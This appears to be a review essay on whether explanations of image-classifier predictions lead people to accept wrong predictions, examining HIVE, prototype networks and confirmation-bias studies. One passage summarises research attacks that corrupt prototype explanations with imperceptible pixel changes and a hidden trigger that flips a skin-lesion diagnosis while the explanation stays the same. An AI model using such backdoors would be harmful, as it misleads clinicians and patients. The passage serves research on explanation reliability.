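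In the 2022 bird study, people shown neighbours rejected fewer wrong predictions than the control group, but the two groups judged different classifiers. In the dog experiment, both groups judged the same classifier, and rejection still fell from 42% to 33% with neighbours. This makes it more plausible that neighbours caused at least part of the difference in the bird study.

The neighbours may still help users overall, because two thirds of the photographs in the pools were errors, far more than in normal use. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that with the natural mix of dog photographs, leaving out the adversarial ones, people shown neighbours would be right 82.9% of the time, more often than with any other display and more often than the model alone (81.1%). Most of the labels in that mix are correct and come with high confidence. People shown neighbours accepted 97% of those, compared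 with 87% in the control group. The neighbours made people more likely to say "yes" in general, so they accepted more errors but also overruled the model less often when it was right.

### Two control groups in a study of text

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) included two control groups that saw no explanations. The study used BERT, a language model from 2018, to answer questions about short passages. Each of the 136 participants judged eight answers, four of them wrong, with the passage in front of them. Every group had at least 15 people. Because the study used text, it can only suggest what might happen with photographs.

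Some groups saw a passage with words highlighted by one of two algorithms or by other people, or with only the answer highlighted. Other groups saw an explanation written by a person or by ChatGPT, or a supporting extract from the passage. The researchers needed two control groups because they used different questions for the highlighting and the written explanations.

Both control groups had the second-highest share of correct judgements in their half of the study. With highlighting, the share was 81% for the better algorithm, 79% for the control group and 72% or 73% for the other three groups. With written explanations, it was 77% for those by people, 73% for the control group and 68% for both ChatGPT's explanations and the extracts. Neither set of differences was significant (*p* = 0.28 and 0.33), so the results don't show that people do better without most explanations.

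Across all nine groups, participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers and rejected only 5% of the correct ones. Pafla and colleagues do not report what share of wrong answers each group accepted, but nine in ten mistakes overall involved a wrong answer. If that proportion held in every group, the control group for highlighting would have accepted about 38% of wrong answers, and people who saw the weaker algorithm's highlights about 50%. With only 60 judgements of wrong answers in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

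People who found the explanations more helpful tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.26), and so did people who trusted the AI more (−0.38). These correlations don't show that persuasive explanations mislead people. Someone who generally trusts AI will accept too many answers in a test where half are wrong, and may also rate the explanations highly whatever they contain.

### How far the effect extends

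Small studies are a problem throughout this literature. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds and no significant benefit from adding explanations to AI assistance. They note that effects on performance can be as small as 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 2 × (2.8/0.07)², or 3,200, people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The dog experiment had about 30 in each group. That is enough to detect a large shift in how readily people say yes, but finding no difference with groups that small, as on ImageNet, does not rule out a small one.

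*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations written by a language model. People made 6,400 decisions with help from an AI, some with the prediction alone and others with an explanation as well. Those who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. Reliance appeared to taper off when the explanations became extremely persuasive.

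*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at whether people changed their own answer after seeing the AI's. When the AI was right, people without AI experience who saw text explanations switched 76.7% of the time, more often than those who saw no explanation. But they switched almost as often, 73.3% of the time, when the AI was wrong. The small gap suggests that the explanations didn't help them judge the AI's answer.

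Another way to test an explanation's influence is to change its content instead of removing it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people classified birds with help from an AI and saw either correct explanations or deliberately wrong or misleading ones. The bad explanations made people less accurate, so at least some participants were using the explanations' content.

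JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* concludes that visual explanations can also bring people's trust in an AI closer to its actual reliability and improve their decisions. It summarises three studies in which people used an AI to help them pick mushrooms, a task where accepting a wrong prediction could be dangerous.

For photographs, the best estimate of the harm is the nine points found for dogs, which applies to lay people comparing breeds they can't tell apart. The results of the digit experiments are in the same direction, but they can't be used to confirm the size of the harm because those experiments used a different scale and a task in which people could see the right answer for themselves. Ford and Keane later tested unfamiliar Indian numerals, but they showed everyone the explanations, so we can't tell from that experiment whether neighbours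 do more harm when people can't read the digits.

It is unclear whether prototypes make people more or less likely to accept a prediction, because the controlled experiments on digits and dogs used whole training images, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree show small patches and, in HIVE, no class name. A control like the one in the digit experiments would be easy to add to HIVE. It would keep the same bird photographs and predictions but show some participants patches from unrelated species. If those participants also accepted 54% of ProtoPNet's errors, the prototypes would not be what persuaded people.

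## Why can the explanation of a wrong prediction look convincing?

A wrong prediction is still the class with the highest score, and a case-based explanation shows the matches that produced that score, which can be fairly good. A viewer may miss the error because the explanation leaves out the evidence for other classes, because the model measures similarity differently from people, or because the matches shown don't determine which class scores highest.

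### The missing evidence for other classes

Suppose a model compares a photograph with three prototypes for each of two bird species, then adds up the similarity scores, giving each a weight of 1. The bird belongs to species A.

| Species | Similarity scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 6.5 |
| B (predicted) | 2.9, 2.6, 1.2 | 6.7 |

B's score is 0.2 higher than A's, so the user sees B's three matches, two of them strong. The page doesn't show that A scored almost as high, or that the best single match of the six was one of A's. If these were the only two species, the softmax would give B a probability of 55%. If each of A's scores had been 0.5, B's probability would have been 99%, and the user would have seen the same three matches.

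A wrong prediction's explanation can look convincing because of a selection effect. The model predicts the class with the highest total score, so when it is wrong, the class it chose scored higher than the true one. A species whose prototypes all match the image badly seldom gets the highest score, so people seldom see its explanation.

The ProtoPNet in HIVE compared each of its 1,669 remaining prototypes with all 49 cells of a photograph and kept only the best match for each prototype. This took about 82,000 comparisons per photograph, and a participant saw the results of about eight. With so many comparisons, some wrong species will have several good matches by chance.

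Heatmaps show the same effect. *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* reports that, for misclassified birds, the hottest point of a GradCAM heatmap fell on the bird 83% of the time when the heatmap explained the wrong prediction, and 73% of the time when it explained the true species.

On ImageNet the order was reversed (82% and 91%), perhaps because those photographs often contain several objects and the measure counted only the one that matched the true label. Accuracy in locating the object probably did not persuade people anyway, since Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between it and people's confidence in a prediction.

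### What looks alike to a model may not look alike to a person

A prototype explanation lets the viewer check by eye whether a part of the photograph looks like a particular patch. This check is useful only if the model's measure of similarity roughly matches the viewer's.

HIVE gives some evidence that people and these models judge similarity differently. Participants rated pairs of patches from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar), and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' own scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, which is almost no relationship. *This looks like what?* reproduces an example in which ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993, close to the maximum of 1, to pairs that may look quite different to a person. If many scores fall in such a narrow range, the lack of variation would lower the correlation even if people and the model agreed fairly well.

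The ProtoPNet result is less clear than Kim and colleagues suggest. They report rank correlations of −0.52 in the agreement task and −0.25 in the distinction task, neither significant, and conclude that there is a gap between the model and people. But they describe the result as the lack of a significant *negative* correlation, which implies that a negative value would have meant agreement. This would make sense if they had numbered the prototypes from most to least similar.

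The published *p*-values (0.12 and 0.49) are what these correlations would give with only ten data points. With ten points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be significant. So a correlation of −0.52 could reflect moderate agreement that the test was too small to confirm.

Davoodi and colleagues ran a larger and more direct test. They trained six prototype models on images of birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. For comparison, they added a method that finds recurring image patches without classifying anything. Participants saw two matches at a time, each showing a prototype and the region the model had paired with it. They chose the match whose regions were conceptually closer, or answered "both" or "none". The team outlined only the regions that had responded most strongly, to avoid ProtoPNet's oversized rectangles.

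Across 1,984 of these comparisons, people judged only 43.0% of the matches to be close even for the best model, TesNet. The figure was 40.4% for ProtoPNet and 35.0% for ProtoTree. In another part of the study, though, people found about 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes meaningful when shown them alone, so its main problem was what it matched those prototypes with.

These figures could be too low, because people were asked to pick the closer of two matches and might have passed over a good match shown beside a better one. The detailed results show little sign of this. People accepted 49% of ProtoPNet's matches when they were shown beside matches from TesNet, its strongest competitor, but only 31% beside matches from the weakest method.

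### Good matches for reasons nobody can see

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that similarity scores and visible similarity can come apart in both directions. They trained three ProtoPNets on bird photographs, each with a different underlying network. (HIVE's participants later judged a ProtoPNet trained by the same team.)

In one experiment, researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which the model had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the picture. They changed the pixels in a few regions by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice, to raise the prototype's score elsewhere in the photograph and lower it at the head. The model then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the original match. It still predicted the right species in every case, so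 someone can corrupt an explanation without affecting the prediction.

In the other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, as might happen if a dataset combined pictures from two sources. After training, they took compressed test photographs that the model classified correctly and replaced them with the uncompressed originals. The two versions looked nearly identical to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply. The model had been relying partly on traces of compression, while its explanation appeared to show matching parts of birds.

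Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution based on these results but don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They illustrate both effects with selected examples, so the experiments show that the effects can occur but not how often. They consider the problem minor for birds, because people can easily spot a flawed explanation, and more serious in medical imaging. People can indeed spot a head matched with a stomach, but nobody could spot the compression problem by looking at the patches, however well they knew birds.

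ProtoViT is a newer prototype model. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that people found ProtoViT's reasoning clearer than ProtoPNet's and its prototypes more coherent. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT normally takes its prototypes from photographs of the right species. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) made it take them from photographs of cars instead, and it still classified birds with 85% accuracy. How a prototype looks to a person can therefore have almost nothing to do with how well it works for the model.

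Baniecki and Biecek argue that confirmation bias could hide such a mismatch from users, especially if the display shows only small patches. They cite HIVE, but its participants saw patches of birds, and most people would surely notice a headlight. A second attack in the same paper, on a model that diagnoses skin lesions, would be harder to notice. It plants a hidden trigger that changes the diagnosis from benign to malignant but leaves the explanation unchanged.

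### Should a poor match make people doubt the prediction?

Suppose the explanation for the prediction "lorikeet" is that the wing in the image looks like a lorikeet's wing. If the two wings look nothing alike, the viewer no longer has the stated reason to believe the prediction. Some doubt is reasonable, but how much depends on whether poor matches are more common when the model is wrong.

Davoodi and colleagues did not separate correct predictions from wrong ones, but nearly all their models were at least 70% accurate, so most of the matches probably came from correct predictions. Even so, people judged most matches to be poor. Suppose that 60% of matches look poor when a prediction is correct and 70% look poor when it is wrong. If half the predictions are wrong, one poor match raises the probability of an error only from 50% to 54%. A viewer who rejected every prediction with a poor match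 would reject most of the correct ones.

Davoodi and colleagues explain that a prediction can be correct even when the prototypes match the photograph poorly, because the photograph only has to be closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of any other class. In an extreme case, they trained TesNet to sort animals into seven groups using only seven prototypes. It was about 88% accurate, although its prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions it matched them with.

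HIVE's participants rated the matches as more similar, on average, when they accepted a prediction than when they rejected it. In ProtoPNet's agreement task, the averages were 2.9 out of 4 for accepted predictions and 2.0 for rejected ones. For ProtoTree, they were 2.4 and 2.0, so people accepted predictions even though their average rating of the matches was slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Some of those low ratings may have supported the prediction, since ProtoTree also displays prototypes that it classifies as absent from the photograph.

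Closely related birds share most of their markings, so people may also fail to doubt a wrong prediction because the matches don't look poor. Newer models may not solve this. In the user study for *Tell me why*, the image parts that activated a given prototype belonged to a single human category, such as "breast" or "beak", 86% of the time on average. This makes the prototypes easier to understand, but a match between two breast patches is weak evidence for a species, because every bird has a breast.

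### Ten matches rarely guarantee the prediction

Even someone who saw the exact similarities the model computed might not be able to tell which class it predicted. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with a model that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. A photograph scores 8 for similarity to a royal penguin's beak and no more than 3 for any other prototype. The weighted totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor, and the explanation shows only the best match, the beak.

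A second photograph could have the same score for a royal penguin's beak, but also score 6 for an emperor's beak and 7 for an emperor's yellow neck patch. Royal would still total 115, while emperor would total 137. The explanation "it has a royal penguin's beak" fits both photographs, although the model puts them in different classes.

An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about similarities that guarantees the model will predict the same class for any image where those facts hold. "Latent" means that the facts concern the model's internal representation, not individual pixels. The simplest kind lists the highest-scoring prototypes from all classes. This also limits the scores of the unlisted prototypes, since none can be higher than the lowest score listed.

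Soria and colleagues find such a list by starting with the highest score and checking the worst case. For each class other than the predicted one, they set every unlisted score to the value between zero and the limit that most favours that class. If the prediction could still change, they add the next highest score to the list and check again. They stop when no other class could be predicted.

In the toy case of species A and B, the four highest scores are 3.0, 2.9, 2.6 and 2.5, two for each species, so each has a total of 5.5. A's remaining score could be as high as 2.5, so A could still win. Adding B's 1.2 brings B to 6.7 and limits A to 6.7 as well, because A's remaining score can then be at most 1.2. It therefore takes five of the six scores to show that A cannot overtake B, and even then A could tie. If A's scores had all been 0.5, B's three scores would have been enough, because A could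 have reached at most three times 1.2, or 3.6.

A narrow win therefore needs a longer list than a clear one. Many errors are probably narrow wins, which would help explain the results Soria and colleagues got when they applied the method to ProtoPNets trained on seven datasets. The table shows the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee the prediction.

| Images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
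|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 217 | 352 |
| Flowers | 194 | 526 |
| Cats and dogs | 68 | 123 |
| Cars | 12 | 141 |
| Everyday objects and animals, 10 classes | 37 | 62 |
| Everyday objects and animals, 100 classes | 868 | 941 |
| Handwritten digits | 9 | none in the sample |

ProtoPNet's usual explanation lists ten prototypes. Except for digits, the average number needed is always above ten, and wherever the sample included wrong predictions, these needed more prototypes on average than correct ones. Soria and colleagues suggest that the number needed could indicate the model's uncertainty. They also conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading, but averages can't establish that. Correctly classified cars needed only 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may well have been enough for many of those photographs.

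A guarantee is also a strict standard, because it has to hold for every combination of scores that the list allows, including combinations that no real photograph would produce. Davoodi and colleagues used a looser test. They deleted all but the ten highest-scoring prototypes and checked whether the model still made the same prediction. ProtoPNet usually did, but ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between species, made the same prediction for only 12% of bird photographs.

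The strict test gives the opposite ranking. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that measure similarity in other ways. On average, guaranteeing a prediction about birds took 314 prototypes for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net, which bases each class on a small number of prototypes. The paper does not report correct and wrong predictions separately. ProtoPNet has far more prototypes than ProtoPool, which leaves many more unlisted scores that could in theory combine to favour a rival class, even if they rarely do.

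HIVE's participants had less information than either test requires, because they saw only the predicted species' prototypes. A list of the highest scores puts an upper limit on the score of every species not listed. HIVE's display gave no such limit, so participants could not tell from it whether another species had scored almost as high as the predicted one.

### What a perfectly careful reader would conclude

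The hypothetical reader in this section knows how the display was made, remembers what it leaves out, and never concludes more than the pictures support. She is not a bird expert and can see only what is on the screen.

Leaving out the rival classes would not make a careful reader overconfident. She knows that a wrong prediction also comes with its best matches, so good matches reassure her only to the extent that correct predictions usually have better ones. But she can't detect the error in the toy case, because a narrow win for B looks the same to her as a clear one. She has to rely on how often the model is right, and if it is usually right, she will sensibly accept B. A careless reader would also accept B, but would mistake its good matches for proof that the bird is a B.

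A careful person would not mistake ten matches for a guarantee. But if nobody had told her that the model used hundreds of other scores, she could still think the display showed the whole calculation.

The difference between human and model similarity is harder to guard against. An attentive reader will notice if the model matches a head with a stomach. But if two wings look alike and the model matched them because of compression artefacts, she will conclude that it recognised the wing, however carefully she looks. She may still identify the bird correctly, despite misunderstanding why the model matched the wings.

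Accepting a wrong prediction is therefore not in itself a sign that someone read the explanation badly or favoured an answer they already believed.

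## Is this confirmation bias?

HIVE's results don't show that people accept wrong predictions because of confirmation bias. Confirmation bias concerns how people handle evidence, and an acceptance rate records only what they concluded. People could also accept 60% of wrong predictions because they tend to answer yes, trust machines by default, or reasonably expect the model to be right most of the time. The label fits better in studies where people have their own opinion before they see the model's prediction, although that evidence has problems too.

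### What psychologists mean by the term

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or "a hypothesis in hand". People do this without meaning to, so a lawyer who deliberately argues one side of a case isn't showing confirmation bias. People can show the bias even when they have no personal stake in the answer, as they did in experiments Nickerson describes.

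The best-known of these is a task that Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter tells a participant that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule. The participant has to discover the rule by proposing other triplets and hearing whether each one fits. People often guess "successive even numbers" and try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, so they grow more confident. But if the rule is any three numbers in ascending order, they can discover their mistake only by trying a triplet that breaks their guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

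Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that many results labelled confirmation bias are better understood as a "positive test strategy", in which people test cases they expect to have the property they are looking for. This can be a good way to discover a mistake. If the rule were "successive even numbers below 100", someone who had guessed "successive even numbers" could find the error by trying 200, 202, 204. The strategy fails in Wason's task because the rule is broader than the guess. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* also points out that people can solve the task with rational strategies other than trying to disprove their guess.

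Wetherick objected in 1962 that a triplet doesn't show why someone chose it. Nickerson explains that a person who tries 3, 5, 7 may be hoping to confirm "numbers increasing by two" or to rule out "ascending even numbers". HIVE has the same problem, since the answer "correct" doesn't show how the participant arrived at it.

Wason's task tests how people search for evidence, but HIVE's participants had almost no opportunity to search. They saw a fixed set of pictures, and in the prototype groups all the patches came from the model's explanation of its prediction. People in the ProtoPNet group also had to rate every pair, so they couldn't skip the poor matches. Any confirmation bias must therefore have mainly affected how participants interpreted or weighed the pictures.

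To demonstrate biased interpretation, a researcher has to show that people read the same evidence differently depending on what they believe. Nickerson cites 1989 work by Deanna Kuhn, whose participants interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether they favoured the theory it related to. In an equivalent test with birds, everyone would see the same pairs of patches. The researcher would tell half the participants that the pairs came from the species the model had predicted, and the other half that they came from a species it had ruled out. If the first group saw more similarity, that would be confirmation bias.

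### The case for the label

Kim and colleagues write that the agreement task measures how much confirmation bias an explanation method produces. They don't describe a mechanism in detail, but a plausible one is that participants take the prediction as a hypothesis and the explanation as evidence for it. They see nothing that suggests another species, so they don't ask whether the evidence would fit another species equally well.

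Psychologists call this last mistake pseudodiagnosticity. A good wing match is weak support for a prediction if wrong predictions come with good wing matches almost as often as correct ones do. Nickerson reports that Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom argued in 1983 that this mistake accounts for much of what others had called confirmation bias. HIVE's participants could hardly have avoided it, because they saw only one explanation of a known error before the test.

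Further support comes from a 1991 review in which the psychologist Derek Koehler concluded that people become more confident in a hypothesis after explaining why it might be true. He argued that explaining a hypothesis requires them to treat it as true for the time being, which changes how they look for and judge evidence. His conclusion concerns people who come up with the explanation themselves, whereas HIVE's participants were given one. The prototype groups came closest to explaining the predictions themselves, because they rated each match, but on average they accepted no more wrong bird predictions than the heatmap groups did.

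### The case against it

HIVE hid the class names, so participants had no prior belief about which species the model had named, and few could have identified the bird themselves. This is quite unlike the everyday idea of confirmation bias, in which people defend an opinion they already hold. The term may still apply, because Nickerson's definition covers any hypothesis in hand, including "the model got this one right".

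A more serious difficulty is that confirmation bias strengthens whichever judgement people already lean towards, whether that is "correct" or "incorrect". Nickerson notes that someone who believes a hypothesis is false shows the bias by favouring evidence against it. A participant who distrusted the model would therefore take a doubtful match as a sign of error. Confirmation bias can explain an acceptance rate above half only if most people start out inclined to believe the model. But that inclination could produce the high rate without any distortion of the evidence.

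HIVE also has no standard for what an unbiased person would conclude, and even a careful person would accept some wrong predictions. *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* describes the wrong predictions of high-performing models as often convincing.

### Other accounts, and how to test them

Many people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, which would raise acceptance of both correct and wrong predictions. Default trust in machines would have the same effect, because people would assume the program knew better and wouldn't check its answer closely. A reasonable expectation that the model is usually right would also have this effect, since it is a good reason to accept most predictions.

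Four changes to the agreement task would help to separate these accounts. The table shows how each change would affect the wrong-acceptance rate under each account.

| Account | Ask "Is this prediction wrong?" | Say that the model is right half the time | Reveal the prediction after people have judged the pictures | Replace the pictures with unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Falls if the question sets the hypothesis; otherwise stays the same | Falls, but not all the way to half | Falls | Falls a little, because people still find some likeness |
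| Habit of answering yes | Falls below half | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Default trust in machines | Stays the same | Changes little | Stays the same | Changes little |
| Expectation that the model is usually right | Stays the same | Falls to about half | Stays the same | Falls if people notice the mismatch |

The most direct test of confirmation bias is to change when people learn the prediction. Participants would first rate patches from several species without knowing which species the model had chosen, so they would have no hypothesis to favour. Reversing the question to "Is this prediction wrong?" is a good test of the habit of saying yes. But if people then accepted fewer predictions, the cause would be unclear, because the new question might also give them a new hypothesis to confirm.

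Kim and colleagues did not run any of the four tests in this form. The closest they came to reversing the question was a version of the ProtoTree study in which participants had to look for a fault, by identifying the first step they disagreed with. Participants' overall score barely changed, but they could still have accepted fewer wrong predictions if they also accepted fewer correct ones.

Other experiments suggest what stating the accuracy might do. Yin and colleagues (2019), as cited in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), found that telling people a model's accuracy affected their trust in it, but less so once they had seen the model at work. In the dog experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people accepted far more of the errors that came with a high confidence score, which may mean they took reported reliability into account.

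The digit experiments included unrelated digits, and the dog experiment included heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier. These pictures were almost irrelevant to the predictions. In both cases, people judged errors more leniently when they saw nearest neighbours than when they saw these pictures, so the pictures' content seems to have mattered.

A simple habit of answering yes can't explain everything in HIVE either, because it would lead people to accept correct and wrong predictions equally often, and they accepted more of the correct ones. The habit could still explain why people accepted more than half of each kind, but so could default trust or a reasonable expectation.

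### Did people accept what looked similar, or see similarity in what they had accepted?

In HIVE, people gave ProtoPNet's matches higher similarity ratings when they accepted a prediction than when they rejected it (2.9 against 2.0). This might seem to show biased interpretation, but Kim and colleagues take it as a sign that participants understood how the model reasons. On this reading, people judged how alike the pairs were and accepted the prediction if they were similar enough.

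The influence could equally have run the other way. Someone who glanced at the page and felt that the model was probably right might have rated the pairs generously to match. Participants had to rate the pairs before they judged the prediction, but this doesn't rule that out, because they knew from the start that the pairs were the model's reasons for its answer, and they could see all the pictures while rating the first one.

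The gap could even arise if people's similarity ratings and their judgements of the predictions had no influence on each other. Some people use the upper end of every scale. They would give high similarity ratings and also say "correct" more often, while stricter people would do the opposite. If we pooled everyone's answers, accepted predictions would then have higher similarity ratings on average.

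In the distinction task, people chose between four species, and the display didn't favour any of them. If the gap in the agreement task came from a bias towards the single species on display, it should have been much smaller in the distinction task. It was almost the same, with an average rating of 2.9 for the species people chose and 2.1 for the others. This is weak evidence that people choose what looks similar to them, although they may also have settled on a favourite early and rated its patches generously.

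Asking a separate group to rate the same pairs, without mentioning a model or a prediction, would give a better answer. If HIVE's participants rated the pairs for accepted predictions higher than this group did, the prediction would have changed how they saw the pictures. If the ratings were the same, biased interpretation would not be needed to explain them.

### When people already have an opinion

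Confirmation bias is easier to study when researchers know what people thought before they saw the explanation. Bauer and colleagues studied it this way using a game about lending money. Each of 607 online participants repeatedly decided whether to lend ten units to a stranger. The participant ended up with twenty units if the stranger repaid and nothing otherwise. Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, including gender and scores for competitiveness, patience and agreeableness (roughly, being warm and considerate).

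Participants first made ten decisions alone. They then made twenty more with predictions from a model that was right about 70% of the time. About half of them also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had counted for or against repayment. Finally, they decided again about the first ten borrowers, without the model. Nobody learned whether any borrower had repaid, so a change between the first and last sets of decisions couldn't have come from experience of good and bad loans.

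The bars showed the most weight on competitiveness, patience and gender, and people who had seen them relied on all three more afterwards. The influence of competitiveness on lending rose by 5.2 percentage points per standard deviation of the trait. The bars showed little weight on agreeableness, which had been among the strongest influences on people's own decisions. People largely ignored agreeableness while the bars were visible, but relied on it as much as before once the bars were gone. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, because people kept the lessons that supported their beliefs and dropped the one that contradicted a strong belief.

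That conclusion depends heavily on one trait. The bars also showed little weight for openness, and people did rely on it less afterwards. Bauer and colleagues reply that people's belief about openness was weaker to begin with. If stronger beliefs resist change more, people who had ranked agreeableness as the most important trait should have resisted more than others. The difference was in that direction but was not statistically significant. A simpler possible explanation is that long bars are easier to remember than short ones.

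The same experiment gives little support to the idea that explanations make people accept predictions. People who saw the bars followed the model in 72.2% of their decisions, compared with 77.4% for people who saw only its predictions. Both groups followed it about as often as they thought it was right (70.6% and 71.8% of the time, on average), as we might expect of people who believed what the experimenters had told them about its accuracy.

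Explanations can also pull people away from what they already believe. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) study belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by whether it seems true rather than by the strength of the argument for it. They asked people to guess how language models would answer questions about a passage. They had trained one of the models to find the last word of the question in the passage and answer with that word.

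Without explanations, people guessed this model's answer only 16% of the time and chose the true answer 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after each question. When one of the methods highlighted the words that most influenced the model's answer, people guessed that answer 69% of the time and chose the true one only 6% of the time. Some of them may have read the model's answer off the highlights, but they still set aside what they knew to be true, as the task required.

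Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people's prior knowledge and beliefs about a species couldn't affect their answers. This meant the researchers also couldn't test whether people favour evidence that agrees with those beliefs.

### Pathologists whose mistakes the AI repeats

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024, published at the CHI 2025 conference), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues tested experts who did have a prior opinion. The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated again with help from a real AI system. The system showed its own estimate, one typical tumour cell and one typical normal cell it had detected, and optional dots marking the cells it had found.

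Rosbach and colleagues studied cases where the expert and the AI are wrong in the same direction, which they call false confirmation. In these cases, the expert's final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's for each point by which the AI's estimate differed from the expert's first one. They acknowledge that this doesn't in itself show bias. A person who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate will still have 61% of the original disagreement, however large it was.

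They therefore compared how much weight experts gave the AI's number when it was within 15 percentage points of their first estimate and when it was further away. A weight of 0.60 means that the final estimate rises by 0.60 points when the AI's number rises by one point.

| | AI close to the first estimate | AI far from the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
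| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Experts gave more weight to the AI when it roughly agreed with them, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias. But much of this difference could have come from how the researchers selected judgements for analysis. They kept only cases in which the final estimate was wrong by more than five percentage points. Suppose the true figure is 40%, the expert first says 70%, and the AI says 41%. If the expert adopts the AI's number, the case is dropped from the analysis, but if the expert only moves to 65%, it stays in.

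This removes many of the cases in which experts followed an AI that disagreed with them, and makes the experts look more stubborn than they were. The same cases aren't removed when the AI is close to the first estimate, because there Rosbach and colleagues kept only cases in which the AI was also wrong. An expert who adopts a clearly wrong number is still wrong, and so stays in the analysis. Analysing all the judgements, whatever the final error, would avoid this problem.

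We would also expect the difference in confidence if the experts were unbiased. When two opinions agree, it is normally reasonable to be more confident in both, and the experts had no way of knowing that the AI had made the same mistake. Giving less weight to an estimate far from one's own can be sensible too, especially for someone with fifteen years' experience. Because everyone who saw the AI's estimate also saw the example cells, we can't tell from the experiment whether the explanations made any difference.

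Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to increase confirmation bias, but when they put a ten-second timer on half of the images, the leftover disagreement fell from 0.65 to 0.56 points for each point of initial disagreement. They suggest that automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it, had begun to take over. By the arithmetic above, experts moved 35% of the way towards the AI without a timer and 44% of the way with one. Less "confirmation bias" and more reliance on the AI may therefore be two descriptions of the same change.

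*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) uses the same estimation task to study automation bias. An expert who ends up with the AI's wrong number could be showing automation bias or confirmation bias, and the estimate they made before seeing the AI's helps to tell which. If that first estimate was right, the AI caused the error, whereas if it was wrong in the same way, the AI may have confirmed a mistake. HIVE doesn't collect a first estimate.

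Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Wysocki and colleagues, that comes closer to biased interpretation. Clinicians deciding whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19 used the AI's explanations to justify their first decision, but kept that decision when the explanations contradicted it. They treated an explanation differently depending on whether it agreed with the view they already held.

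### Does an early impression of the model last?

People can also form an opinion about the model itself. If its first few answers look good, they may decide it is reliable and then read later explanations in its favour. Confirmation bias would then make the order of right and wrong answers matter, even if the total number of errors stayed the same. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system do well early relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

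Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing a face, with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

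In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 photographs, and 60% of the classifier's boxes were in the right place. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. Pesenti and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the classifier's box that the participant's final box covered.

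The order made a small difference, and only for wrong boxes on difficult photographs. Average agreement with these was 19% among people who had seen most of the errors early, and 24% in each of the other groups. A lasting first impression would cause a difference in this direction, and it makes sense that the effect appeared where the face was hard to see. But the groups gave the classifier almost identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

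In the second experiment, 354 people completed one session with a classifier that was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate, and were then told that it had been updated. The second session was the same for everyone. Average agreement in that session was 63%, 62% and 61% for the three groups, and the accuracy they had seen earlier had no significant effect. Participants may have treated the updated classifier as a new one, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest.

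People were also good at rejecting wrong boxes. In the first experiment, average agreement with them was 18%, and even someone who moved every box to exactly the right place would have averaged 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes overlapped the correct position by a quarter. These participants could usually find the face for themselves, while HIVE's participants had no independent way to identify the bird. First impressions of a model might matter more when people can't check its answers, but first impressions can't explain HIVE's average rates, because each participant saw the correct and wrong predictions in random order.

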